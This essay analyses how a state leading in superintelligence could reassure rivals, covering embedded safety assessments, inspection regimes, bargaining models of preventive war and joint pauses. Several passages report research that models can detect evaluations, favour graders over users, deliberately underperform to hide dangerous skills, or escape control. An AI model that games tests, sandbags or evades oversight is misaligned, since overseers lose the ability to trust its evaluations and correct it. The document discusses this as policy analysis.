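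OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce and the company Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. METR's alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

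The publication terms, described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), would worry a foreign government. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised.

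Governments have made only loose commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China, the two governments whose fears matter most here, did not sign.

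Beijing would need a say in choosing inspectors like these before it could rely on them. At present the companies choose their assessors, and METR is an American organisation. The inspectors would need access to every large run, including those in government or military projects, for as long as the runs continue, because inspections at one company can't rule out a secret programme elsewhere. Someone other than the company would have to settle disputes over redactions, perhaps a neutral panel that sees the full text. The arrangement would also need the force of a treaty, since a voluntary programme could end just when the findings became alarming. The companies have so far offered access and publication, but not the power to stop a run.

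All of this would be hard for the US government to accept. Foreign inspectors with such access could learn things useful in a war, so an assurance about safety may create other dangers.

### Following the rules and being safe

Even perfect inspectors could confirm only that the developer kept its promises. *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board published by CADE, describes verification as independent confirmation of things like how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. A system could pass all of these checks and still be unsafe.

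Nuclear inspectors have an easier task than AI inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses its safeguards to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Its inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but an AI inspector has no comparable measure of whether a model will obey. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally have states approve a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe. They consider the science too underdeveloped for that and propose limits on computing power instead.

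Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model can do well on a safety test without behaving better elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it directly on cases like those in the test also raised its score, but it did no better in separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A treaty that makes release depend on a test gives developers a strong reason to train on similar cases. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because developers can guess what kind they are.

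Models may also learn to please their graders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its joint work with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over their users' instructions as reinforcement learning goes on. That work also found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Such a model could pass all the agreed tests because it recognised them as tests.

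Aarne and Petrie suggest showing through testing that a model lacks some dangerous skill, such as the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. If it lacks the skill, its intentions matter less. But a model might hide a skill by deliberately doing badly on the tests, and the approach gets less useful as models improve. A superintelligence would have the dangerous skills by definition, so only its behaviour could reassure anyone, which is what the tests measure least well.

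Inspections could reassure a rival without proving that a project is safe, as long as they gave it enough confidence not to attack. Patell and Guest make a similar argument about promises not to dominate. As an invented example, suppose a rival believes there is a 20% chance that the project will produce a system that escapes, and would attack if the chance were above 10%. If inspections caught 60% of dangerous systems in time, the risk would fall to 8% and the rival could hold off. If they caught only 30%, the risk would be 14% and it would still attack. Nobody knows the real catch rate, and it would probably fall as systems became more capable and better at passing tests, so a rival that was reassured one year might not be the next.

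Inspectors can also give a rival more time to respond. With people on site, the rival might learn of a problem while engineers can still stop the system, and could invoke its right to a halt instead of launching a missile. For this to work, inspection has to keep pace with the research. If AI sped up progress tenfold, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, ten months' worth of ordinary progress would take place between monthly inspection reports. The halt would also have to cover copies of the model already at work inside the company, because stopping a training run doesn't stop them.

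## Assurances that ease one fear and deepen the other

Even if safety inspections worked perfectly, a rival could still have a reason to attack. AI speeds up AI research, and this feedback loop could put one state too far ahead for the others to catch up. Aarne and Petrie imagine a worldwide agreement in which special chips enforce safety rules, and warn that even if it removed all risk of losing control, "this basic destabilizing dynamic could remain".

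Safety work can also worsen the fear of dominance. A government that trusts its AI can do more with it and has less reason to wait. If that government also runs the safety rules, it gains power over everyone else's AI.

### Why a safer project can be more threatening

A government can't rely on a weapon that might ignore its orders, so making an AI more obedient can also make it more useful as a weapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma. An extremely capable AI with the wrong goals might take power for itself, but one that does what its operators want would let them take power. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that a technique could in principle prevent an AI takeover without helping the AI's owner dominate anyone.

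One possible assurance is an AI that refuses some orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence should follow principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They want to protect American democracy from whoever controls the system, but developers could presumably also train it to refuse to disarm China. That would reassure Beijing only if it believed Washington hadn't kept a second version without that training.

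The danger of losing control also gives a government a reason to hold back, and safety work weakens that reason. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If its own risk of losing control had been 30%, it would have waited. Safety work that cut the risk from 30% to 10% would therefore have led the United States to start the project that China feared.

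Safety research can also weaken an agreement not to race. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that values winning the race at 1.5 times the present balance of power and has a 75% chance of winning if it defects first. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 as long as no catastrophe happens, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. A catastrophe risk of about 11% would cancel that advantage. Aarne and Petrie find this encouraging, since even a fairly small danger could hold an agreement together. But if safety research brought the risk down to 5%, defecting would be worth more than staying in.

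Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a more detailed model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms can only end up racing. If it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

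Their model also shows that faster progress in safety encourages restraint, because firms that go no faster than is safe give up less by waiting. But research that makes a reckless pace less deadly encourages racing. In practice, the same discovery might have both effects.

The companies' latest safety pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. A Chinese official who feared American dominance could conclude that American superintelligence will arrive just as soon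 and work better.

Safety rules can also lock in a lead. A seemingly neutral ban on training stronger models until their developers can show that they are safe would stop everyone except the leading state if only that state knows how to show it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States wins first and then oversees a safety regime, raises this problem in an extreme form. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war beforehand, and that Washington could afterwards either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow it with acceptable losses. Chips that need a licence to run raise the same worry on a smaller scale, since whoever issues the licences could shut down a competitor's data centre and call it a safety measure.

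### A rough calculation

An invented formula helps to show when safety work would reassure a rival and when it would alarm it:

Perceived harm = P[qC + (1 − q)uD]

P is the chance that the leading state's project succeeds in building superintelligence, and q is the chance that the state then loses control of it. C is the harm that loss of control would cause. u is the chance that the state dominates others if it keeps control, and D is the harm of being dominated. All five are the rival's estimates, which may be wrong.

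Suppose the rival considers catastrophe and domination equally bad, so C and D are both 100. Safety work cuts q from 0.3 to 0.05. It also raises P from 0.5 to 0.8, because the developers no longer have to keep pausing their work and their government no longer hesitates.

| The rival's view of the leading state | Harm before safety work | Harm after safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to dominate (u = 0.1) | 18.5 | 11.6 |
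| Likely to dominate (u = 0.9) | 46.5 | 72.4 |

The last figure, for instance, is 0.8 × (5 + 0.95 × 90). With these numbers, safety work reassures a rival that thinks the chance of domination is below about 27% and alarms one that thinks it is higher.

The whole increase comes from the change in P. If P had stayed at 0.5, the suspicious rival's perceived harm would have fallen from 46.5 to about 45.3. So a leading state that wants its safety work to reassure a suspicious rival should also show that the work won't speed up the project.

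Even that fails with a rival that would rather risk extinction than be dominated. If D is 200 and P stays at 0.5, perceived harm rises from 78 to 88. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older race model in which "enmity" between competitors ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, a competitor's victory is as bad as a disaster. An official who believed "Better dead than Red" would consider that victory worse than a disaster, which would require a setting above 1.

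The formula has no dates, although a project that might succeed next year is more alarming than one that might succeed in 2045. It holds u fixed, although leaders who trust their AI may be more tempted to use it. It leaves out the rival's own AI project, which could also go wrong, and anything the rival might gain from the leading state's success, such as new medicines. It also leaves out what the rival would lose by attacking. If an attack were certain to stop the project and the rival lost 60 on the same scale by attacking, the suspicious rival would hold off at 46.5 and attack at 72.4.

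### What inspectors see besides compliance

Letting a rival check the safety work creates a military problem, because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets and targets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because of this risk, which leads them to refuse the unrestricted inspections that could remove the fear of cheating.

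In their model, a state that has promised not to build a weapon won't secretly break its promise as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors notice an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which a cheat loses when the other side finds out. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. (This version leaves out a discount for future payoffs.)

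How likely inspectors must be to notice the effort depends heavily on G. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 20 and k is 1. Inspectors then need a 39% chance of noticing the effort if G is 100, and a 94% chance if G is 200. Superintelligence might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which would make G very large, so inspectors would have to see nearly everything.

The more inspectors see, the more their government can gain by using what they learn to attack or arm. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing of military value, two states could always find a deal, no matter how much they wanted the weapon. When inspection reveals a lot, there may be no level of it that is thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

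Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would exploit their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never settled whether Iraq still had the programmes, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed inferior. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

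*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would help each side judge whether the other is close to something dangerous, but a saboteur could use the same information to decide where and when to strike.

News about capabilities can do harm even if nobody attacks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which states can trade safety for speed. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information makes most races safer, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the outcome. A race to superintelligence might be one of those exceptions.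 Secrecy is also risky, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that can hide its progress is more tempted to break a truce.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. Satellites can already see the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would need, so admitting that they exist reveals little. A state could also keep the computers that train superintelligence separate from those that run its military AI. Katzke and Futerman think states would tolerate some leaks because an agreement would be so valuable.

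That seems reasonable for counting data centres, but checking safety is more intrusive. To judge whether a system is under control, inspectors have to learn what it can do, including how well it can break into foreign networks, which is a military secret. Sealed tests that reveal only a pass or a fail would help, but for the next few years inspections would depend heavily on people walking around and asking questions.

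Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and privately owned sites than for a secretive one whose military runs the sites. American companies could probably admit inspectors more safely than Chinese ones, at least until the Pentagon became involved at their sites. Beijing might therefore reject mutual inspections even if it had no plan to cheat.

### When equality spreads the danger

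A leading state could ease its rival's fear of dominance by giving it the model's weights or by letting it catch up. Aarne and Petrie use the term "balance-of-power guarantee" for an assurance that AI won't put one state far ahead of the others.

Sharing the weights means more people can lose control of the system. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with two holders and 40% with ten. But every copy would have the same flaws, so the failures wouldn't be independent. Sharing would therefore add less to the chance of a disaster, but the disaster could start in several countries at once.

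In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a moderately hostile state that trails the leader won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Giving that state the technology would let it catch up.

Sharing might slow the race, though. In Gan's model, competing companies take 18 months to complete the last stretch of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, taking 69 months. Gan warns that real releases come late, leave things out, and reach foreign rivals. A government might therefore slow the race by sharing everything immediately, but probably not by sharing last year's AI model.

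Equal computing power also leaves less time to respond to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower that is six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So an assurance that gave a rival equal computing power would require more inspection, which would expose more secrets and targets.

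Some evidence points the other way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about governments, but desperation is a plausible motive for recklessness, and helping a rival catch up might remove that motive. However, a rival may be most dangerous when it is slightly behind, because a gamble could still win the race. If so, sharing that cuts its lag from two years to three months could make it more reckless, even though it has less to fear.

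### Designs meant to answer both fears

The easiest option is to share safety methods but not models. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Sharing these methods is worth doing, but it mostly addresses the fear of lost control. Unlike a lock on a warhead, an alignment method also makes the recipient's technology more useful.

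Aarne and Petrie suggest putting the leading state's best model on tamper-resistant chips in the rival's data centres. The rival could use the model privately but couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leading state couldn't take the model back. This is a serious attempt to address both fears, but a state with ten times as many chips could still run ten times as many copies, and one compromised device might be enough to leak the model.

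They also consider a mutual veto, in which each side can disable much of the other's AI computing. They expect states to use the veto rarely and to treat it mainly as leverage, as in a less explosive form of MAIM. It would work against both dangerous projects and bids for dominance. But once armies and power grids depend on AI, being able to switch off another country's chips is a way to dominate it. A veto limited to new training runs would be safer but harder to build.

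Another design gives every chip a set of rules that can change only when all or most participating states sign the change, so no state could quietly rewrite them in its own favour. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one free of them. Aarne and Petrie admit that this might make the design unacceptable to important states.

A long joint pause comes closest to answering both fears. Under Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and safety research would continue throughout. In the formula, q falls while P stays low, which lowers perceived harm for any rival that doesn't consider domination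 worse than catastrophe.

The pause probably would not last. Computing power keeps growing in Gan's model, so the longer the pause runs, the faster a state that cheated could overtake the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. With illustrative numbers, both states find the pause worth keeping for 18.9 months. Adding matched safety research that they can verify would extend this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring instead would extend it to 31.8, but Plan A needs 60. Freezing the number of chips as well would remove the cause of the shrinking response time, but that is a much bigger concession.

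The end of the pause is also a problem, because a leading state that still had its lead in 2040 would restart with a much safer project and no remaining reason to go slowly. A rival that expected to be dominated would see this as the 72.4 in the table.

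## Why promises about future power are hard to believe

A leading state that expects to pull far ahead could promise to leave its rival alone afterwards. The rival would have to decide today whether to believe that a much stronger state will keep that promise later. Political scientists have studied promises of this kind for decades, mostly while trying to explain why wars happen.

### Why war is a puzzle

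Much of this work starts from a puzzle that Fearon (1995) set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thirty years before his essay on AI and nuclear weapons. War destroys lives and property, so two states could both do better by agreeing beforehand to the division they would reach by fighting. That a government expected to gain from a war doesn't explain why it fought, because it should have gained even more from a deal.

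Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. One has a 70% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker one. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting. Political scientists call this span the bargaining range, and the approach the bargaining model of war. The range is as wide as the combined cost of the war, so as long as war costs something, some deal is better for both states than fighting.

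Fearon finds two convincing reasons why sensible governments might miss a deal they would both prefer to war. One is private information. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Russia therefore offered too little. Japan couldn't correct the mistake, because Russia would have ignored boasts and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

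The other reason is a commitment problem, a situation in which both sides would gain from a deal but one will later have reason to break it, so the other refuses it. Fearon assumes here that each government understands the other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. War can follow anyway. (He also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, but finds this less convincing, since governments can usually take turns or pay each other off.)

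The difference matters for assurances because openness helps with private information but may do nothing for a commitment problem, and can even bring war closer. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and fought once it was fairly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy.

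### Two gunslingers

Fearon illustrates one version of the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They could therefore avoid a duel by agreeing to leave each other alone. But the town has no sheriff to enforce the agreement, and neither man can believe the other's promise, because each knows the other would shoot him in the back if he had the chance.

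People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep agreements without an outside enforcer. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer loses that customer's business, and two countries can keep a trade deal going because each will retaliate if the other breaks it. The gunslingers can't rely on this, because the betrayal they fear would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon points out that it makes no difference how long they expect to live in the same town.

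No authority enforces agreements between states, and a decisive strategic advantage would give one state a clear opportunity to attack. But states rarely conclude that an attack is therefore inevitable. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they didn't reason that somebody was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks the temptation to strike first mostly makes other causes of war worse, by narrowing the range of deals that would hold.

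Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a race to superintelligence gives states different preferences from the gunslingers'. They think each state should most prefer that nobody builds the system, because whoever builds it is quite likely to lose control of it and be destroyed. They call this situation a trust dilemma, and in it a believable promise to hold back as long as the other side does would be enough. This works only between governments that share this view of the danger. A government that expects to keep control of its system would still prefer to build it while its rival holds back, and Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment could change a state's incentives when it thinks its survival is at stake.

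### A promise made today about tomorrow

The gunslingers are equally matched, but in an AI race one side expects to become much stronger, which raises the problem of preventive war. Slantchev (2014) works through a version of this problem short enough to solve by hand in *National Security Strategy*, lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego.

Two states divide something worth 1 today and do the same again tomorrow. They can fight on either day, and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is losing ground. In the AI case this is the rival, which may be growing in absolute terms but is falling behind. The model has four quantities:

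- pH is the rival's chance of winning a war today, while it is still relatively strong.
- pL is its chance of winning tomorrow, after the leading state has pulled ahead.
- cA is what a war would cost the rival.
- cB is what a war would cost the leading state.

A war today is worth 2pH − cA to the rival, because winning gives it the whole prize on both days. To prevent that war, the leading state has to offer the rival at least as much.

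It can give up everything today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow is the difficulty. By then the leading state could fight and expect to get 1 − pL − cB, so it won't accept less than that, and the rival can't count on more than pL + cB. The best peace that the rival can believe in is therefore worth 1 + pL + cB. It attacks if war is worth more than this, which after rearranging is

2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

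The left side is the share of today's prize that the rival would need to stay at peace. If it exceeds 1, the rival needs more than the whole prize. Two examples, with costs of 0.1 for each party, show this.

| | Rival's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | Rival's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war today to the rival | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Most it can get today in peace | 1 | 1 |
| Most it can count on tomorrow | 0.2 | 0.15 |
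| Best peace it can believe in | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| Share it needs today | 0.9 | 1.15 |

With the smaller fall, the leading state can keep the peace by handing over 90% of today's prize, but with the larger fall, even the whole prize is 0.15 less than it would need to hand over.

The leading state would gladly hand over everything in the second case, since it would still have at least 0.85 tomorrow and a war today is worth only 0.5 to it. Both states would also prefer a 70 to 30 split in the rival's favor on both days to war, because the rival would get 1.4 instead of 1.3 and the leading state 0.6 instead of 0.5. The leading state may sincerely want to promise this split. But tomorrow a war would be worth 0.85 to it, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.3, and both governments can work that out today. The promise fails because of the incentives the leading state will have tomorrow, and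 Slantchev stresses that nobody is lying.

### Fear of the later peace

In this model, the rival attacks today because it dislikes the terms it would have to accept tomorrow, even though no war would take place then. Fearon makes the same point about the 1991 Gulf War. The United States fought to stop one government from controlling so much of the world's oil that it could dictate terms. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had kept Kuwait and gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia.

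A leading state's promise never to attack doesn't resolve a rival's fear of AI dominance. Beijing could believe that Washington would never use a superintelligence to start a war and still expect to lose every later dispute over Taiwan, trade and shipping.

Fearon also gives the example of 1914, when German leaders took serious risks partly because they feared Russia's growing power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia had good reason to promise restraint there if that would have prevented an attack. Fearon thinks the promise wasn't worth proposing because it was so obviously unenforceable. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one. He argues that this problem made German leaders much more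 willing to gamble, not that it caused the war by itself.

### Large and rapid shifts

Powell shows that three situations that look different can lead to war for the same reason, which is that power shifts by a large amount in a short time. A state may be growing faster than its neighbour. It may gain a big advantage by striking first, so a neighbour that keeps negotiating gives it that advantage. Or the two may be bargaining over something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights.

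Powell's condition compares the shift in a single period with the amount the two sides would save by not fighting. In a version with no last day, in which fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, a patient state that is losing ground attacks if

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning from one period to the next. If war destroys a fifth of everything, any sudden fall of more than 0.25 is enough. The fall from 0.7 to 0.05 easily qualifies. But if it happened in three equal steps, with a chance to renegotiate after each one, no single step would be large enough.

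With the longer future in this version, a state that is already behind can also have good reason to attack. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.4 to 0.05, the condition for attacking holds, because even a poor chance of securing its position for good is better than decades of accepting whatever the other side offers. The two-day model is misleading here because it seems to rule out such an attack, since the rival attacks only if it has a better than even chance of winning today.

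How much a war would destroy matters just as much. If fighting would destroy half or more of what the two sides are dividing, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the condition. A full nuclear war would surely destroy more than half of what the United States and China have to divide, so on this reasoning neither should start one over AI.

A rival loses much less through sabotage than through war, so sabotage is more tempting, but it is also less decisive. In these models a war settles the dispute permanently, whereas spoiling a training run might delay a project by six months. Slantchev describes a variant closer to the sabotage in MAIM, in which each battle only slows the shift in power and the fighting goes on until the remaining shift is small enough to bargain over. A rival in that position would have reason to sabotage a project repeatedly.

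### Whether superintelligence would shift power this way

The argument applies to superintelligence if the shift in power is large, if it is fast, and if the winner escapes later punishment. Mazarr gives reasons to doubt all three.

He doubts that the shift would be large because he expects AI to become superhuman in some fields well before others, so neither country would face an advance in every field at once. He argues that in biology, scientific discovery more broadly, and strategic decision-making, causes interact in such complicated ways that a huge increase in intelligence would not bring a proportional increase in results.

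That makes a sweeping advantage less likely, but a country might not need one. Powell's analysis of strategic territory includes a case in which a small piece of land, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes who would win. An uneven advance in AI could have the same effect, for instance by giving one country a reliable way to find submarines. Powell finds that the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 if war destroys a fifth of the prize. An ability that cancelled the rival's nuclear deterrent would be big enough, but a better drone or code-breaker wouldn't.

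Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and says that many of its benefits will take years to have any practical effect because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. Rendall and colleagues report similar doubts about speed among sceptics, but they also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that, within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times faster. The delays Mazarr describes also apply more to submarines and factories than to cyberweapons, which a government can copy and use as soon as they work.

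The results of the models depend on how far power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next, so the pace of AI progress has to be compared with the pace of diplomacy. Many small shifts are reassuring only if diplomats can meet between them. In 2026, Washington and Beijing took four months to go from discussing AI guardrails to agreeing on an incident channel. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, more than three years of progress would happen in that time.

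The last premise, that the winner escapes punishment, depends heavily on nuclear weapons. Slantchev observes that even a state certain to lose a war keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. In the two-day model, those losses are the cB in pL + cB. If a superintelligence could disarm the rival, the leading state would lose almost nothing in a war tomorrow. In the peaceful example, setting only tomorrow's cB to zero lowers the value of the best credible peace from 1.2 to 1.1, the same as the value of war.

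Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. If he is right, this cost will stay very high. Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that if progress is gradual, no single moment offers a chance of absolute hegemony, and a country that abuses its lead in one field can expect retaliation in others. Both arguments suggest that rivals will have to go on dealing with each other instead of settling everything in one confrontation.

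Mazarr's case is strongest here. Each premise is plausible, but the preventive-war argument needs a combination of them. If a large advantage took fifteen years to arrive and left the rival's missiles working, both governments would have plenty to bargain with. But the premises aren't independent. If AI did take over AI research and speed it up tenfold, the shift in power would probably be larger as well as faster, and a weapon that could disarm the rival would be less far-fetched. Mazarr also accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He expects leaders to see that progress is gradual, but that would be hard for governments that have trouble finding out what a foreign laboratory is doing.

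### What uncertainty does

The two-day model assumes that everyone sees the shift coming and knows its size. The paper *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the usual models predict.

Suppose the rival in the second example thinks there is only an even chance that its prospects will fall from 0.7 to 0.05, and that they will otherwise stay the same. The share it needs today drops from 1.15 to about 0.83, and peace is possible again. It would attack only if it thought the fall was more than about 77% likely. This supports Patell and Guest's view that a rival's doubts make reassurance feasible.

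Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, sees uncertainty as the main danger. She worries that governments will misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions during a long, murky period before human-level AI arrives, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A government has a reason to wait if it doesn't know whether AI will ever be decisive, but it has a reason to panic if it knows AI would be decisive and can't tell whether its rival is a month or five years away.

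### Building up is a choice

Economies grow whether or not anyone intends to threaten the neighbours, but a weapons programme is a decision that other states can try to deter. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument that he and Alexandre Debs base on this difference. They hold that ordinary economic growth rarely causes large, rapid shifts in power, and that most such shifts come from military investment. If the investment is perfectly visible, they argue, peace always prevails, because a state considering a weapons programme knows that its adversaries would see it and attack, and so doesn't build.

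War then requires uncertainty. If a state might build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished, its adversaries may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro give the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as an example. They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against a country that isn't arming. Applied to AI, this suggests that better tools for sabotage would lead to more attacks on data centres that were only serving customers.

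The argument is close to the logic of MAIM, and it explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections alongside their threats. But it fits AI less well than it fits a weapons programme. A foreign government can see a data centre being built without knowing what runs inside it, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes and missiles. Much of the investment is also commercial. Washington might give up a missile under threat, but it seems very unlikely to give up the growth of its largest companies. The same research that improves a product for office workers may also lead toward superintelligence. AI therefore falls between a weapons programme and economic growth.

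The peace that Debs and Monteiro describe also depends on the leading state giving up the project and its benefits. A state that wanted to keep some of those benefits would need to offer something else.

### When rising states have reassured

If the model were complete, preventive wars should be common. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one, though Slantchev considers that something of an exaggeration. Well-known counterexamples include the early 1950s, when American leaders knew that the Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear weapons but didn't attack.

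In *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, a doctoral dissertation at Emory University, Fuerst (2010) argues that the standard account treats the rising state as too passive. A state that is about to grow stronger doesn't want to be attacked beforehand, so it has good reason to limit its gains to what the other side can accept. Fuerst models this using game theory and finds that reassurance should be common and often work.

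What happens depends mainly on how large the shift is compared with the cost of preventing it. When the shift is small, the declining state won't fight, and the rising state can ignore its worries or even bully it. When the shift is large enough to make an attack tempting, the rising state has reason to reassure. Sometimes it doesn't, and the declining state attacks. Fuerst has a historical case for each:

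- West Germany, from 1949 to 1955, wanted to recover economically and rearm, which frightened France. It joined the European Coal and Steel Community and accepted limits on its new army. France stopped obstructing its recovery.
- Nazi Germany, from 1933 to 1938, saw that France was unwilling to use force against its rearmament. It moved troops into the Rhineland and later annexed the Sudetenland.
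- Egypt, from 1952 to 1956, did little to calm Israel's fears. Its government thought an attack unlikely, and President Nasser worried that a conciliatory policy would damage his standing at home and in the Arab world. Israel invaded the Sinai in 1956.

Fuerst finds that gestures that merely waste money have no strategic value here. The useful steps are political promises that would be damaging to break and real limits on the rising state's strength. They work by reducing the commitment problem, not by revealing good intentions.

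The West German case is encouraging because it shows that rising states can make promises that others believe while stronger states are around to enforce them. West Germany was under Allied occupation until 1955, and foreign troops stayed afterwards. It couldn't have abandoned the limits a few years later without facing much stronger states. The leading state in AI would be in a very different position, because with a decisive strategic advantage it would face no stronger state.

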